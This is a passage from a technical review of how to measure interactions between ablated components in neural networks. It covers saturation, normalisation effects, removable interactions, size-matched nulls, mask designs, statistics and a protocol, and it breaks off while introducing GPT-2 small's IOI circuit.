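The left-hand column shows *additive effects that saturate*. The contributions add up exactly, but the measure starts close to its ceiling, so the first removal barely lowers it. A researcher who sees little damage from one removal and a lot from two might conclude that a backup has failed, when the intact network had more support than it needed to reach a high probability.

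Accuracy is the extreme case, because it depends only on whether the margin is above zero. Suppose ten heads each add 0.4 logits for "Mary" and the rest of the network favours "John" by 1.8. The margin is 2.2, and each removal lowers it by exactly 0.4, so the answer stays right until the sixth head is removed. If three of the heads are treated as component A and another three as component B, removing either group leaves the answer right and removing both makes it wrong. An OR gate would give the same result, even though the heads here are only taking part in a majority vote.

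Averaged over many prompts, accuracy changes gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. If the intact margins are normally distributed with mean 2.2 and standard deviation 1, accuracy changes as follows.

| Heads removed | Average margin | Accuracy | Accuracy lost at this step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 98.6% | |
| 1 | 1.8 | 96.4% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 91.9% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 84.1% | 7.8 |
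| 4 | 0.6 | 72.6% | 11.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 57.9% | 14.6 |

Removing the fifth head lowers accuracy more than six times as much as removing the first, although all ten heads are identical. Accuracy that holds up at first and then collapses is therefore not evidence that a network compensated until its backups ran out.

### How normalisation changes the logits

Rushing and Nanda worked out how a change in the normalisation factor affects a logit, for a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel. No other head or MLP receives such a head's output, so only the final normalisation can respond when the head is ablated.

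Let x be the final residual stream, u the unembedding direction of the right token, and S the factor by which the model divides x. This factor is proportional to the length of the stream. The intact logit is

logit = (x · u) / S.

Ablating the head changes x by an amount h and changes S to S′, so the new logit is (x · u + h · u) / S′. At the original scale, the change in the head's direct effect is ΔDE = (h · u) / S. Substituting this and subtracting the intact logit gives

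Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

If the stream gets shorter, S/S′ is greater than one. The first term is then a gain, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies the existing logit. The second term is the head's lost contribution, magnified by the same ratio. Since the existing logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution, the gain can offset much of the loss.

For example, suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. By Rushing and Nanda's measure, the self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output. The same formula applies to the margin, with the margin in place of the logit, because taking the difference between two logits does not cancel a factor that multiplies both.

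The stream usually gets shorter because components tend to write in similar directions. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the stream shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement seldom restores the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above one on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head's own contribution to that logit had been positive.

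Across several models, they estimated that normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect, again on the tokens where that effect was largest. The figure is rough because dividing by small direct effects produced extreme values, so they capped each token's share between 0 and 100%. They point out that an average of 30% could partly mean that normalisation restores more than the whole contribution on 30% of tokens. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. One later study attributes at most 4.5% to normalisation.

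Normalisation can also create an interaction. Suppose two last-layer heads each contribute 0.5 to a margin of 10, and removing either one gives a ratio of 1.02. If both write the same vector and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to it, removing both gives a ratio of about 1.027. Each single effect is then 0.31 and the joint effect is 0.76, so the interaction is +0.14. If the heads write in perpendicular directions instead, the interaction is only about +0.01. Normalisation distorts the comparison between direct and single effects in both cases, but it distorts the interaction much more when the heads write the same vector.

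Rushing and Nanda suggest, among other remedies, holding the normalisation factor at its intact value during the ablation. In the example, the drops are then exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. With the factor fixed, the logits are no longer those the damaged model would produce, so a researcher who also wants to know how the model would behave needs a second set of runs in which the factor can change.

### Interactions that no rescaling can remove

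Psychologists met the same problem in memory experiments. They measure how often people recall a word, but they want to know how much information the memory holds. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an experiment in which recall falls faster in one condition than in a second. The information could be fading faster in the first condition, faster in the second, or equally fast in both, depending on the curve that links information to recall.

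Loftus asked which interactions survive every *monotone rescaling*, meaning any change of scale that keeps larger values larger. In an experiment with two factors at two levels each, an interaction survives only if the effect of one factor changes direction depending on the other. For ablations, removing B must do damage when A is present but help when A is gone, or the reverse. If the direction never changes, some rescaling makes the effects exactly additive. A nonlinear rescaling can also make two additive effects interact.

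Even when a network really does compensate, the sign of the interaction can depend on the output measure. The backup network from the six examples has a margin of 4 when intact, 3 with either one component removed and 1 with both removed. The interaction in logits is therefore +1, which is superadditive. Expressed as odds, e^m, the margins become 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7. Each single removal lowers the odds by 34.5, and the joint removal lowers them by 51.9. This is less than the sum of the two single effects, 69.0, so the same compensation is subadditive in odds.

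Logits are still the better choice here. Memory researchers did not know on which scale, if any, their effects added up, but in a transformer that scale is the logit margin. With normalisation fixed, any departure from additivity in the margin must therefore come from inside the network.

The counterweight, the duplicate signals, the relay and the silent backup are borderline cases, because in each of them one removal has no effect under one condition. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, put such cases in a separate category. In theory, no strictly monotone rescaling can remove the interaction in these cases, but classifying a case this way requires showing that an effect is exactly zero, and small effects are hard to detect when performance is near its ceiling. Wagenmakers and colleagues also reviewed a year of one psychology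 journal and found that only 4 of 66 significant two-by-two interactions clearly changed direction.

A clear reversal does occur in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open language model. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) ablated single output rows of an MLP layer. Each row holds the weights the layer uses to write to one coordinate of the residual stream.

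| Rows removed from layer 7 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 749 | 2.2% |
| 161 | 287.2% |
| Both | 2.1% |

Removing row 749 slightly harms the intact model, but it almost completely restores a model that has lost row 161. No monotone rescaling of these numbers can make the effects additive. A mistake in restoring the weights between runs would produce the same pattern, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separate code and got the same values. They do not propose a mechanism. Both rows are in the same layer, so the interaction must arise in later layers. Some heads in the IOI circuit also reverse their effect.

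Loftus's rule applies to numbers that have all passed through the same curve. It doesn't directly apply to an average over tokens, because each token's margin passes through the curve separately before averaging. If a component helps on some tokens and harms on others, its average effect could therefore reverse without any interaction in the margins, so a reversal in average loss needs checking token by token.

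Knowing that a curve is S-shaped is no more informative than knowing that it is monotone, because an S-shaped curve bends both ways. But the logistic function bends only one way above a probability of 0.5. Loftus's results for curves that bend one way imply that if two removals both do damage, and the probability stays above 0.5 in all four runs, then additive or subadditive damage in probability means subadditive damage in the margin. Superadditive damage in probability is ambiguous. If the probability stays below 0.5 instead, additive or superadditive damage in probability means superadditive damage in the margin, and subadditive damage in probability is ambiguous.

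### Telling one curve from many interactions

Mutations often interact, meaning that two together change an organism or protein by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Geneticists call this *epistasis*. In *global epistasis*, the mutations' effects add up on a hidden trait, such as a protein's stability, and a single curve converts that trait into the measured quantity. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* (2023), a review, notes that such a curve can also produce apparent interactions among three or more mutations. Geneticists have developed ways to test whether one curve can explain many interactions at once.

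*Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* examined mutations in part of a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Excluding mutations that destroyed the enzyme's function, about 90% showed some strong sign of epistasis. A model that added up the mutations' energy changes and then converted the total to fitness with a single curve explained most of this epistasis, with a correlation of 0.81 for the logarithm of fitness.

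Tzanakakis and colleagues ran a similar kind of comparison on DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. They chose ten MLP rows, ablated them in many combinations and measured the rise in loss on 256 stretches of the human genome. They then compared four ways of predicting the damage, a sequence they took from Erramilli:

- The naive additive model sums the measured effects of removing each row alone.
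- The globally rescaled model multiplies that sum by one fitted constant.
- The fitted additive model estimates a separate effect for each row from the combined ablations.
- The pairwise model adds a term for each of the 45 pairs of rows.

They fitted the models on 78 combinations, used 20 more to tune them and tested them on another 20. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. When the ablation halved each row's weights, the naive model scored −0.023, the fitted additive model 0.517 and the pairwise model 0.888. When it set the weights to zero, the fitted additive model scored 0.581 and the pairwise model 0.790.

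To check that the result did not depend on one particular split, Tzanakakis and colleagues split the same combinations in 100 other ways. The pairwise model had a smaller average error than the fitted additive model in all 100.

| Model | Half strength | Full ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive additive | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| Globally rescaled | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Fitted additive | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise | 0.92 | 0.76 |

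Each step in the sequence tests a different reason for the naive model's failure. If the single ablations had the right proportions but the wrong overall size, one constant would fix the predictions. Erramilli reports a case where one constant raised the R² of a gradient-based estimate from 0.818 to 0.960. If the single ablations had misjudged some rows more than others, the fitted additive model would be enough. In DNABERT-2, neither correction predicted nearly as well as the pairwise model, so the effect of removing one row appears to depend on which others are missing. The pairwise model's lower score at full ablation suggests that larger interventions also cause interactions that a pairwise model cannot describe.

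But the sequence does not fully rule out a bent scale. Multiplying by a constant stretches a scale without bending it, and none of the four models applies a curve to the sum. Pair terms can imitate such a curve. In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (2025), a model with specific interactions and a model with one global curve both fitted the same antibody data well, but gave different estimates of how much some mutations mattered. A stricter test would fit the curve and the pair terms together. *MoCHI* (2024) describes software that does this for genetic data and applies it to the 3,072 combinations of 12 mutations that affect how cells process one human gene.

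The strongest pair in DNABERT-2, rows 264 and 294 of layer 9, provides some evidence against a single curve. Removing row 264 raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing row 294 raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, an interaction of +2.0118. These full ablations alone are not conclusive, because removing either row raises the loss whether or not the other is present, and a sufficiently bent curve could produce all three increases.

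The half-strength result is harder to explain this way. Suppose each row contributes a fixed amount to a hidden sum, halving a row removes half that amount, and one rising curve converts the total removed into a rise in loss. Halving both rows then removes the average of their two contributions, so the loss should rise by between 0.0064 and 0.0218. But the interaction at half strength was +0.0528, and since halving either row alone should also raise the loss, the joint rise would have to exceed 0.0528. A single curve over the average loss therefore does not fit, unless halving a row's weights removes much more than half of its contribution. The earlier caution about averaging over tokens applies here too.

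Even if the interaction is real, the two rows cannot be compensating for each other, because they belong to the same layer. The cause could be passive duplication or compensation by a later component.

### Which measure suits which claim

The best measure for testing whether components vote independently or compensate is the logit margin on each prompt, with the final normalisation factor held at its value in the intact network. Ordinary text often has no obvious wrong answer to compare with, so Rushing and Nanda used the right token's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any shift that affects all logits equally, which would not change the probabilities.

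If a study recorded only the probabilities of the two names, p and q, the margin can still be computed as ln(p/q). The probabilities must be converted before any averaging, because the average margin can't be computed from average probabilities.

Accuracy, probability or loss may be the right measure for a claim about how much worse a model performs after losing two components, and normalisation should be allowed to change as it would in use. "Removing both heads lowers accuracy by 40 points, and removing either one alone lowers it by 5" is a valid statement about the model's reliability. It becomes misleading only when a researcher takes the extra 30 points as evidence of a backup.

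Some claims concern the model's whole output rather than one pair of answers. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) builds an additive prediction for this purpose, but for a different intervention, which adds the weight changes from two rounds of fine-tuning to one model. For ablations, the same method would add the logits from the run without A to those from the run without B and subtract the intact logits. Converting the result to probabilities gives the distribution expected under additivity, which can then be compared with the joint run's distribution using a distance measure. This avoids the problem of adding KL divergences, but a distance has no sign, so it cannot distinguish superadditive from subadditive damage.

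Zhu and colleagues also found that a pass-or-fail measure can miss an interaction. On raw coding prompts, the interaction for one pair of fine-tuned skills was 6.9 percentage points higher than for another on their distance-based measure. When they instead used the share of programming problems that the merged models solved at the first attempt, the difference was 4.1 points on one benchmark (95% interval −2.4 to 12.6) and −0.1 on the other (−2.7 to 2.4). Both results are compatible with no difference, so finding no interaction in accuracy is weak evidence that the components act independently.

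## How should a joint ablation experiment be designed?

A researcher should choose the units, the replacement values and the control removals before measuring any interaction, because each choice can create or hide an interaction, and statistical analysis cannot correct for a poor choice afterwards.

### Units and groups

Whether an interaction appears can depend on the choice of units. The Tracr detector of "A followed by B" described earlier stops being additive when the only units are the current and previous letters. Erramilli compiled two versions of the detector, one storing the answer as a number and the other as a pair of true/false coordinates, and ran both on all 243 inputs of a fixed length. A control program that reported only a property of the current letter was additive in both sets of units.

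Erramilli tested whether the output depended on the interaction by erasing the detector coordinates just before the output and rebuilding them from the two letters. Erasing them lowered the R² for the output from 1.00 to about −0.05 in the numeric program and −0.51 in the true/false program. An additive reconstruction raised both to only about 0.55, while one that included the product of the two letters restored 1.00.

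The additive reconstruction scored much higher when Erramilli tested it on the detector coordinates themselves, with an R² of 0.93 in the true/false program. But most inputs do not contain the pattern, so a reconstruction can score well by being right on those inputs, even if it is wrong when the pattern is present. An ablation experiment has the same weakness if few of its prompts require the behaviour under study.

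If the units are groups of heads, researchers should choose the members using separate evidence, such as earlier work on what each head does. Grouping the heads that interact most strongly in the same data would guarantee a large result. Bigger groups also have more cross-group pairs. A group of three heads and a group of eight have 24, while groups of three and two have six. Erramilli divides a group interaction by the number of cross-group pairs before comparing it with others.

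Compiled programs are less useful for testing whether a method can find interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, no component interacted with the rest of the network on any input. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add.

### How far a replacement moves the network

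Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved a limit on the size of an interaction. Their result concerns one component, M, and its *bypass*, meaning everything that reaches later layers without passing through M. When the prompt changes from clean to corrupted, M's output moves by a vector δM and the bypass moves by δB. In a smooth network,

|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × C,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and C is the greatest curvature of the output measure in the region between the four runs. Curvature is the rate at which a function's slope changes.

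By definition, the interaction is the effect of moving M with the bypass at its clean value, minus the effect of the same move with the bypass at its corrupted value. These effects can differ only if the output's slope in M's direction changes as the bypass moves. Adding up that change over the distances M and the bypass move gives the interaction. If the output is linear in the stream, the slope never changes, so the interaction is zero however far M and the bypass move.

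The argument behind the bound also works for two ablated heads in one layer, though the bound itself does not directly cover two ablated components. Neither head's output depends on the other's, and both heads add their outputs to the same stream. The size of I(A,B) is then at most ‖δA‖ × ‖δB‖ × C, where δA and δB are the changes from the heads' normal outputs to their replacements. For components in different layers, ablating A may change B's output, so replacing B's output can change the stream by a different amount in the joint run than when B is ablated alone.

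Distant replacements can inflate an interaction by a larger factor than they inflate the single effects. Suppose removing A moves the stream by a distance a, removing B moves it by b, and the damage is a + b + 0.1ab. With both distances at 1, each single effect is 1 and the interaction is 0.1. A replacement that doubles both distances doubles the single effects but quadruples the interaction to 0.4.

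In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the outputs were moved. The choice of corrupted prompt also made a large difference. The rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used new names with no repetition.

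The replacement prompt should be distant enough from the original to remove the information in question, and ideally no more distant than that. The closest replacement may not be distant enough. A prompt with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition respond in much the same way. When noising used swapped names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26, but when it used new names, one of them ranked second.

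### Averages, zeros and resampling

Replacing a component's output with its average over similar prompts is a reasonable default. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that averages reduce the risk of activations that never occur in normal operation. Zeros can produce such activations. In Erramilli's true/false program, erasing the detector set both "true" and "false" to zero, which never happens when the program runs normally. The output then became less predictable than if one had always guessed the average. Erramilli treats this as an artefact of the ablation, not as evidence that the detector was harmful.

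Averages can also leak information. If a researcher averages activations separately at each token position, only the longest prompts contribute to the last positions. Li and Janson point out that if one prompt is longer than all the others, the "average" at its end is that prompt's own activation. They avoid this by using one shared value for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

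Repeating the experiment with a second kind of replacement shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did this for the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a span of years with a later year. All six pairwise interactions had the same sign with averages and with resampling. Their sizes were less stable, and one fell from +0.134 to +0.087.

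The replacement for A must also be the same in its single run and the joint run. With resampling, this means choosing the donor prompt once and using it in both runs. Otherwise, the interaction includes the difference between two ways of removing A.

### Control removals

Removing any large set of heads may damage a model, and removing two large sets together may do extra damage regardless of what the heads were doing. Researchers can use a control removal to estimate how much damage to expect from the size of the intervention alone.

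The simplest control is a random set with the same number of heads. Because some layers matter more than others, a researcher may also want to match the number of heads in each layer. The two controls can give very different results. Wang used both to test groups of heads that support copying. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing it destroyed 97.1% of the copying ability. Removing a random set of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads, destroyed 2.9%, while removing a layer-matched set destroyed 90.5%. However, the copying group contained more than half the heads in 17 layers, so the layer-matched set had to include 222 of the group's own heads.

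In GPT-Neo, ablating random control heads destroyed 63.5% of the ability when the controls were matched by size and 97.1% when they were matched by layer. A large loss in GPT-Neo is therefore poor evidence about any particular group of heads.

Gong and colleagues used a stricter control in their search for backup heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in how much their removal hurt task performance and changed the model's output. They chose the sets using one collection of prompts and tested them on another. Removing these matched sets did not reveal the known backups, so revealing them depended on which heads were removed as well as on how badly the model was damaged.

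### The MambaVision study

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) made their control from the signal they removed. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which process a sequence by updating a running state. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six Mamba blocks and six attention blocks in the part they studied. They tested three sizes of the model on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.

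To remove a block, they replaced its output with its average over 256 reference images, which shifts the residual stream by some vector. For the control, called a *size-matched null*, they kept the block's output and added the same vector with its entries shuffled. This moved the stream by the same distance at the same point in the network, but in a direction unrelated to what the block had computed. They averaged the results over ten shuffles. As a further check, they flipped the signs of randomly chosen entries instead of shuffling them.

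Removing single blocks from MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled vectors lowered it by nearly the same amounts. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the two drops differed by only 0.016 points. At the block that would normally count as the most important because its removal lowered accuracy the most, removal caused a drop of 1.13 points and the shuffled vector caused a drop of 1.29. Ablation moved the stream further at this block than at any other, and the attention positions were several times more sensitive than the Mamba positions to a shift of a given size.

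Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two attention-only classifiers to check that it could detect a difference. Removing a block was up to 4.2 points worse than its null in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point worse in Swin-T. The contrast with MambaVision is partly due to how little single blocks matter in that model. The share of the total damage that depended on a block's content was about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T.

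When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type, the results differed clearly from the nulls. MambaVision-T lost 3.90 points when they removed its six Mamba blocks together, compared with 1.06 for the sum of the blocks' single effects. It lost 20.58 points when they removed its six attention blocks together, compared with a sum of 2.96.

A null for a whole group also has to preserve the angles between the blocks' vectors. Two vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2 if they point the same way, but only about 1.4 if they are perpendicular. Shuffling each block's vector separately destroys any alignment and weakens the combined shift. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second null, the *aligned null*, in which all blocks in a stage shared one shuffle. The table gives the damage from joint ablation as a multiple of the summed damage from ablating each block alone.

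| Blocks removed | Real removal | Aligned null |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, all Mamba | 3.67 | 1.62 |
| MambaVision-T, all attention | 6.96 | 2.52 |
| MambaVision-S, all Mamba | 4.04 | 1.87 |
| MambaVision-S, all attention | 5.20 | 2.05 |
| MambaVision-B, all Mamba | 4.76 | 1.59 |
| MambaVision-B, all attention | 8.44 | 1.39 |

These figures are for accuracy, which can fall faster with each removal even when contributions to the margin are additive. That may be why the joint nulls lower accuracy by more than the sum of the single nulls, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the columns. For the attention blocks of MambaVision-T, the single nulls lowered accuracy by about 3.1 points in total, slightly more than the single removals did. Jointly, the aligned null lowered it by 7.81 points and the real removal by 20.58. But equal average drops in accuracy do not guarantee equal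 changes in the margin on each image, so measuring accuracy instead of the margin could still account for some of the gap.

Kousar and Zia interpret the extra damage as compensation. Blocks that duplicate one another's signals would also produce it, and the experiment does not distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence from pairs was weaker. Of the 66 pairs in MambaVision-T, nine had significant interactions after correction for multiple tests. All nine were superadditive and paired blocks of the same type, and in seven the blocks were adjacent. For the four strongest pairs, the loss from joint removal was 0.49 to 2.16 points larger than the sum of the separate losses. With separate shuffles, the nulls produced an excess of at most 0.29 points, so nearly all of the interaction looked specific to the blocks' content. With a shared shuffle, the nulls produced an excess of 0.40 to 1.32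 points, and only one pair still clearly exceeded its null, by 0.84 points (95% interval 0.61 to 1.09).

A single shuffle can give a misleading result. The first block of Swin-T showed a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle, but 0.32 with ten. The averages also need to come from the kind of input being tested. On larger images, averages from the original image size hid a content effect of 0.23 points, which appeared when the averages were recomputed.

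### Removing many components at once

Each pair of heads needs its own joint run, and larger models have far more pairs. GPT-2 small has 10,296, and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 heads, has 523,776.

Designed masks can reduce the number of runs by removing many components in each one. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that specifies which components to remove. If effects add up, each run gives one equation for the individual effects. Suppose removing A and B does 3 logits of damage, removing B and C does 4, and removing A and C does 5. The individual effects must then be 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, although no run removed a component alone. Finding these three effects still takes three runs. But when most effects are close to zero, a fitting method that favors solutions with few nonzero effects can succeed with fewer runs than there are components.

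In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to find the heads behind particular skills. For school mathematics problems in Llama 3.1 8B, removing each head individually took 1,024 evaluations, and removing the five top-ranked heads together then lowered accuracy by 47.9 points. Using 100 masks that removed every head about equally often, the method found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 48.4 points. Purely random masks remove some heads more often than others by chance. Removing the heads found with these masks lowered accuracy by 39.5 points, even with 200 runs.

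The lists of heads were less stable than the damage. On average, the method found only half of the top two heads from the one-at-a-time ranking with 100 masks, and two thirds with 300.

Bair and colleagues assume that effects add and treat interactions as noise, so their method can locate important heads but cannot test whether the heads interact. The estimated effects also depend on how many components each mask removes. In the earlier network with duplicate signals, removing A does 2 logits of damage only when B is missing too. A's average effect is therefore 1 logit if the masks remove each component half the time, but 0.2 logits if they remove each component a tenth of the time.

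To estimate interactions, a researcher adds a column for each pair. The entry is 1 only in runs that remove both members.

| Components removed | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If there are no higher-order terms, the fitted coefficient for AB is the interaction I(A,B).

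Erramilli tested this method on an artificial system with 64 components and a known answer. The 64 single effects and 2,016 pairs gave 2,080 possible terms, but only four were nonzero: two single effects, one pair that mattered only in combination, and one pair that imitated redundancy. At the larger of two doses, every model without pair columns had an R² below 0.5 on new masks, even with 256 runs, whereas including pair columns made the fit nearly perfect.

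Erramilli then reduced the number of runs, and the method still found the interacting pairs and accurately predicted the effects of new masks with 64 runs at the smaller dose and 72 at the larger one. Measuring every pair separately would have taken 2,016 runs. A common rule of thumb for sparse problems gave about 25, so such rules can underestimate the number needed. When Erramilli added noise, the method could still identify the interacting pairs at noise levels that made its predictions inaccurate. Researchers who only need to know which pairs interact can therefore use noisier data than those who need the size of each interaction.

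The saving depends on most terms being zero, which was true here by construction. In a real model with many moderate interactions, the method would need far more runs.

The masks also have to make it possible to estimate each term's effect separately. If the masks always remove A and B together, the columns for A, B and AB are identical, and their effects can't be separated with any amount of data from those masks. To test this, Erramilli gave an irrelevant component the same pattern of removals as one that mattered. The two were indistinguishable on the masks used for fitting, but the irrelevant one could be identified on a separate set of masks in which the patterns differed.

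### When to add interaction terms

A model with thousands of pair terms can fit almost any set of runs, so a good fit is weak evidence that the pairs interact. Erramilli proposes a stopping rule based on masks held out from fitting. The researcher first tries an additive model, then a single fitted constant, as in the DNABERT-2 comparison. Pair terms are justified only if the remaining error is larger than the measurement noise and the pair terms repeatedly reduce it. They did so on the IOI task, but they brought no detectable improvement in a study of refusals by the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, so Erramilli kept the additive model there.

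The rule selects a model for predicting a certain range of removals, so it can miss a backup that matters only outside that range. If a backup matters only once all the main heads are gone, and few masks remove them all, leaving out the interaction barely raises the average error. For this reason, Erramilli's IOI masks removed at least two of the three main heads more often than chance would. Even so, a good additive prediction does not replace the four-run test on the complete groups.

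### Partial removals

Measuring at intermediate doses can distinguish a gradual response from a threshold. The linear backup and the silent backup, two of the six small networks above, both have an interaction of +1 when A and B are fully removed. If A loses only half its signal and B is still fully removed, the interaction is +0.5 for the linear backup and zero for the silent one.

If an interaction is proportional to each dose, halving both doses should leave a quarter of it. For the strongest pair of rows in DNABERT-2, halving both left less than 3%. The interaction therefore grew much faster than the product of the doses, although loss is a nonlinear scale and may account for some of the difference.

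Very small doses also magnify measurement error, because researchers usually divide the measured change by the dose, ε, to compare doses. Larger doses add more error from curvature. In Erramilli's analysis, these two errors in a single effect together have the form pε + q/ε, which is smallest when ε = √(q/p). This compromise suits single effects, but for interactions part of the curvature is the signal, so an experiment on backups should include full removal as well as smaller doses.

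### Statistics for the interaction

All four runs should use the same prompts. Suppose the margins in each run have a standard deviation of 2 logits across prompts, and each run uses 100 prompts. With different prompts in each run, the standard error of the interaction is 0.4 logits. With shared prompts, a researcher can calculate the interaction separately for each prompt, and most of the variation between prompts cancels. If the per-prompt interactions have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error falls to 0.05.

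The confidence interval should be for the interaction, because separate intervals for Δ(A), Δ(B) and Δ(AB) do not show whether the effects are additive. To bootstrap this interval, the researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the interaction from all four runs on those prompts, and repeats this many times. Kousar and Zia used 2,000 repetitions for their intervals. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that studies searching for circuits seldom report any uncertainty.

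Even when the interval around an average effect is narrow, a histogram of the per-prompt values is still needed, because the effect can vary widely across prompts. With 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues obtained narrow intervals for the average denoising effect of each head, but for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation across prompts was larger than the average effect.

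Prompts built from one template may also share a peculiarity. Erramilli used four sentence frames with the names in two orders, and resampled the frames as well as the names when calculating intervals. Resampling the names alone would have measured only how well the result holds for new names in the same frames. Four frames are still a small sample of the ways to phrase the task.

Testing many pairs produces false positives. At the usual 5% level, 66 pairs with no interactions would give about three significant results, and 10,296 pairs would give about 515. Kousar and Zia used the Holm procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For all 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small, the first threshold is about 0.000005. A p-value counted from 2,000 bootstrap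 samples cannot fall below about 0.0005, so the experiment needs either many more samples or a shortlist of pairs. The shortlist must be chosen using different prompts from those used in the test, because the interactions of pairs selected for large interactions will tend to be overestimated in the same data.

An interaction that is not significant may still be large, so additivity needs a separate test. In an *equivalence test*, the researcher chooses in advance the largest interaction that would count as negligible, then checks whether the 90% interval lies within that margin. If the margin is ±0.05 logits, an interval from −0.02 to +0.04 supports additivity, while one from −0.10 to +0.16 is compatible with both additivity and a sizeable interaction.

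Kousar and Zia set their margin at ±0.10 percentage points after a pilot and before the main runs. This margin was smaller than the typical difference between two shuffles of the same block. They also point out that a fixed margin is easy to meet when the effects are tiny, so it helps to report the interaction as a share of the single effects too. Averaging over many blocks or pairs can also make the test too easy, because positive and negative effects cancel. In Swin-T, eight of the 12 blocks had significant content effects, six positive and two negative, but the average was only 0.07 points.

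### A protocol

1. State the claim, the units and the pairs or groups to test. Choose them from earlier evidence or from prompts that the test will not use.
2. Collect prompts from several templates, and make sure that enough of them call on the behaviour.
3. Use the logit margin on each prompt, with the final normalisation factor held at its intact value. Repeat the runs with the factor free to change if the claim is also about how the damaged model would perform.
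4. Replace outputs with averages from the same kind of prompt, and repeat the experiment with resampling. Give each component the same replacement in its single and joint runs.
5. Check the code. A run that replaces nothing should reproduce the intact output, and in the joint run both components should have their replacement values.
6. Run the network intact, without A, without B and without both, on the same prompts. Save the outputs of the other components for later analysis.
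7. Remove random sets matched in size and depth. Add size-matched nulls with at least ten shuffles, and preserve the alignment between the components' vectors.
8. Repeat the runs at two or more intermediate doses.
9. If there are too many pairs to test separately, use balanced masks that remove many components at once. Add pair terms only if they improve predictions for held-out masks, and test any pairs found this way with the four runs in step 6.
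10. Calculate the interaction for each prompt. Plot the distribution, give a bootstrap interval for the average and correct for the number of pairs.
11. Conclude that the effects add up only if the interval lies within a margin fixed before the main runs. If the interaction is clearly positive, measure whether B's output changes when A is removed.

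## What has the test found in the best-studied circuit?

In the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, removing the main heads and their known backups together does more than twice as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately. But most of the known backups hardly respond to the loss of the main heads, and the largest interaction involves heads that push towards the wrong name.

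### The circuit and its groups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that perform the task. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0. On 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the average margin was 3.56 logits, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

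The circuit's 26 heads together find the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name to the output.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that a name has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Carry information about each token to the next position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use the previous-token heads' output to signal the repetition as well |
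| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn later heads' attention away from the repeated name, the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to, usually the right one |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
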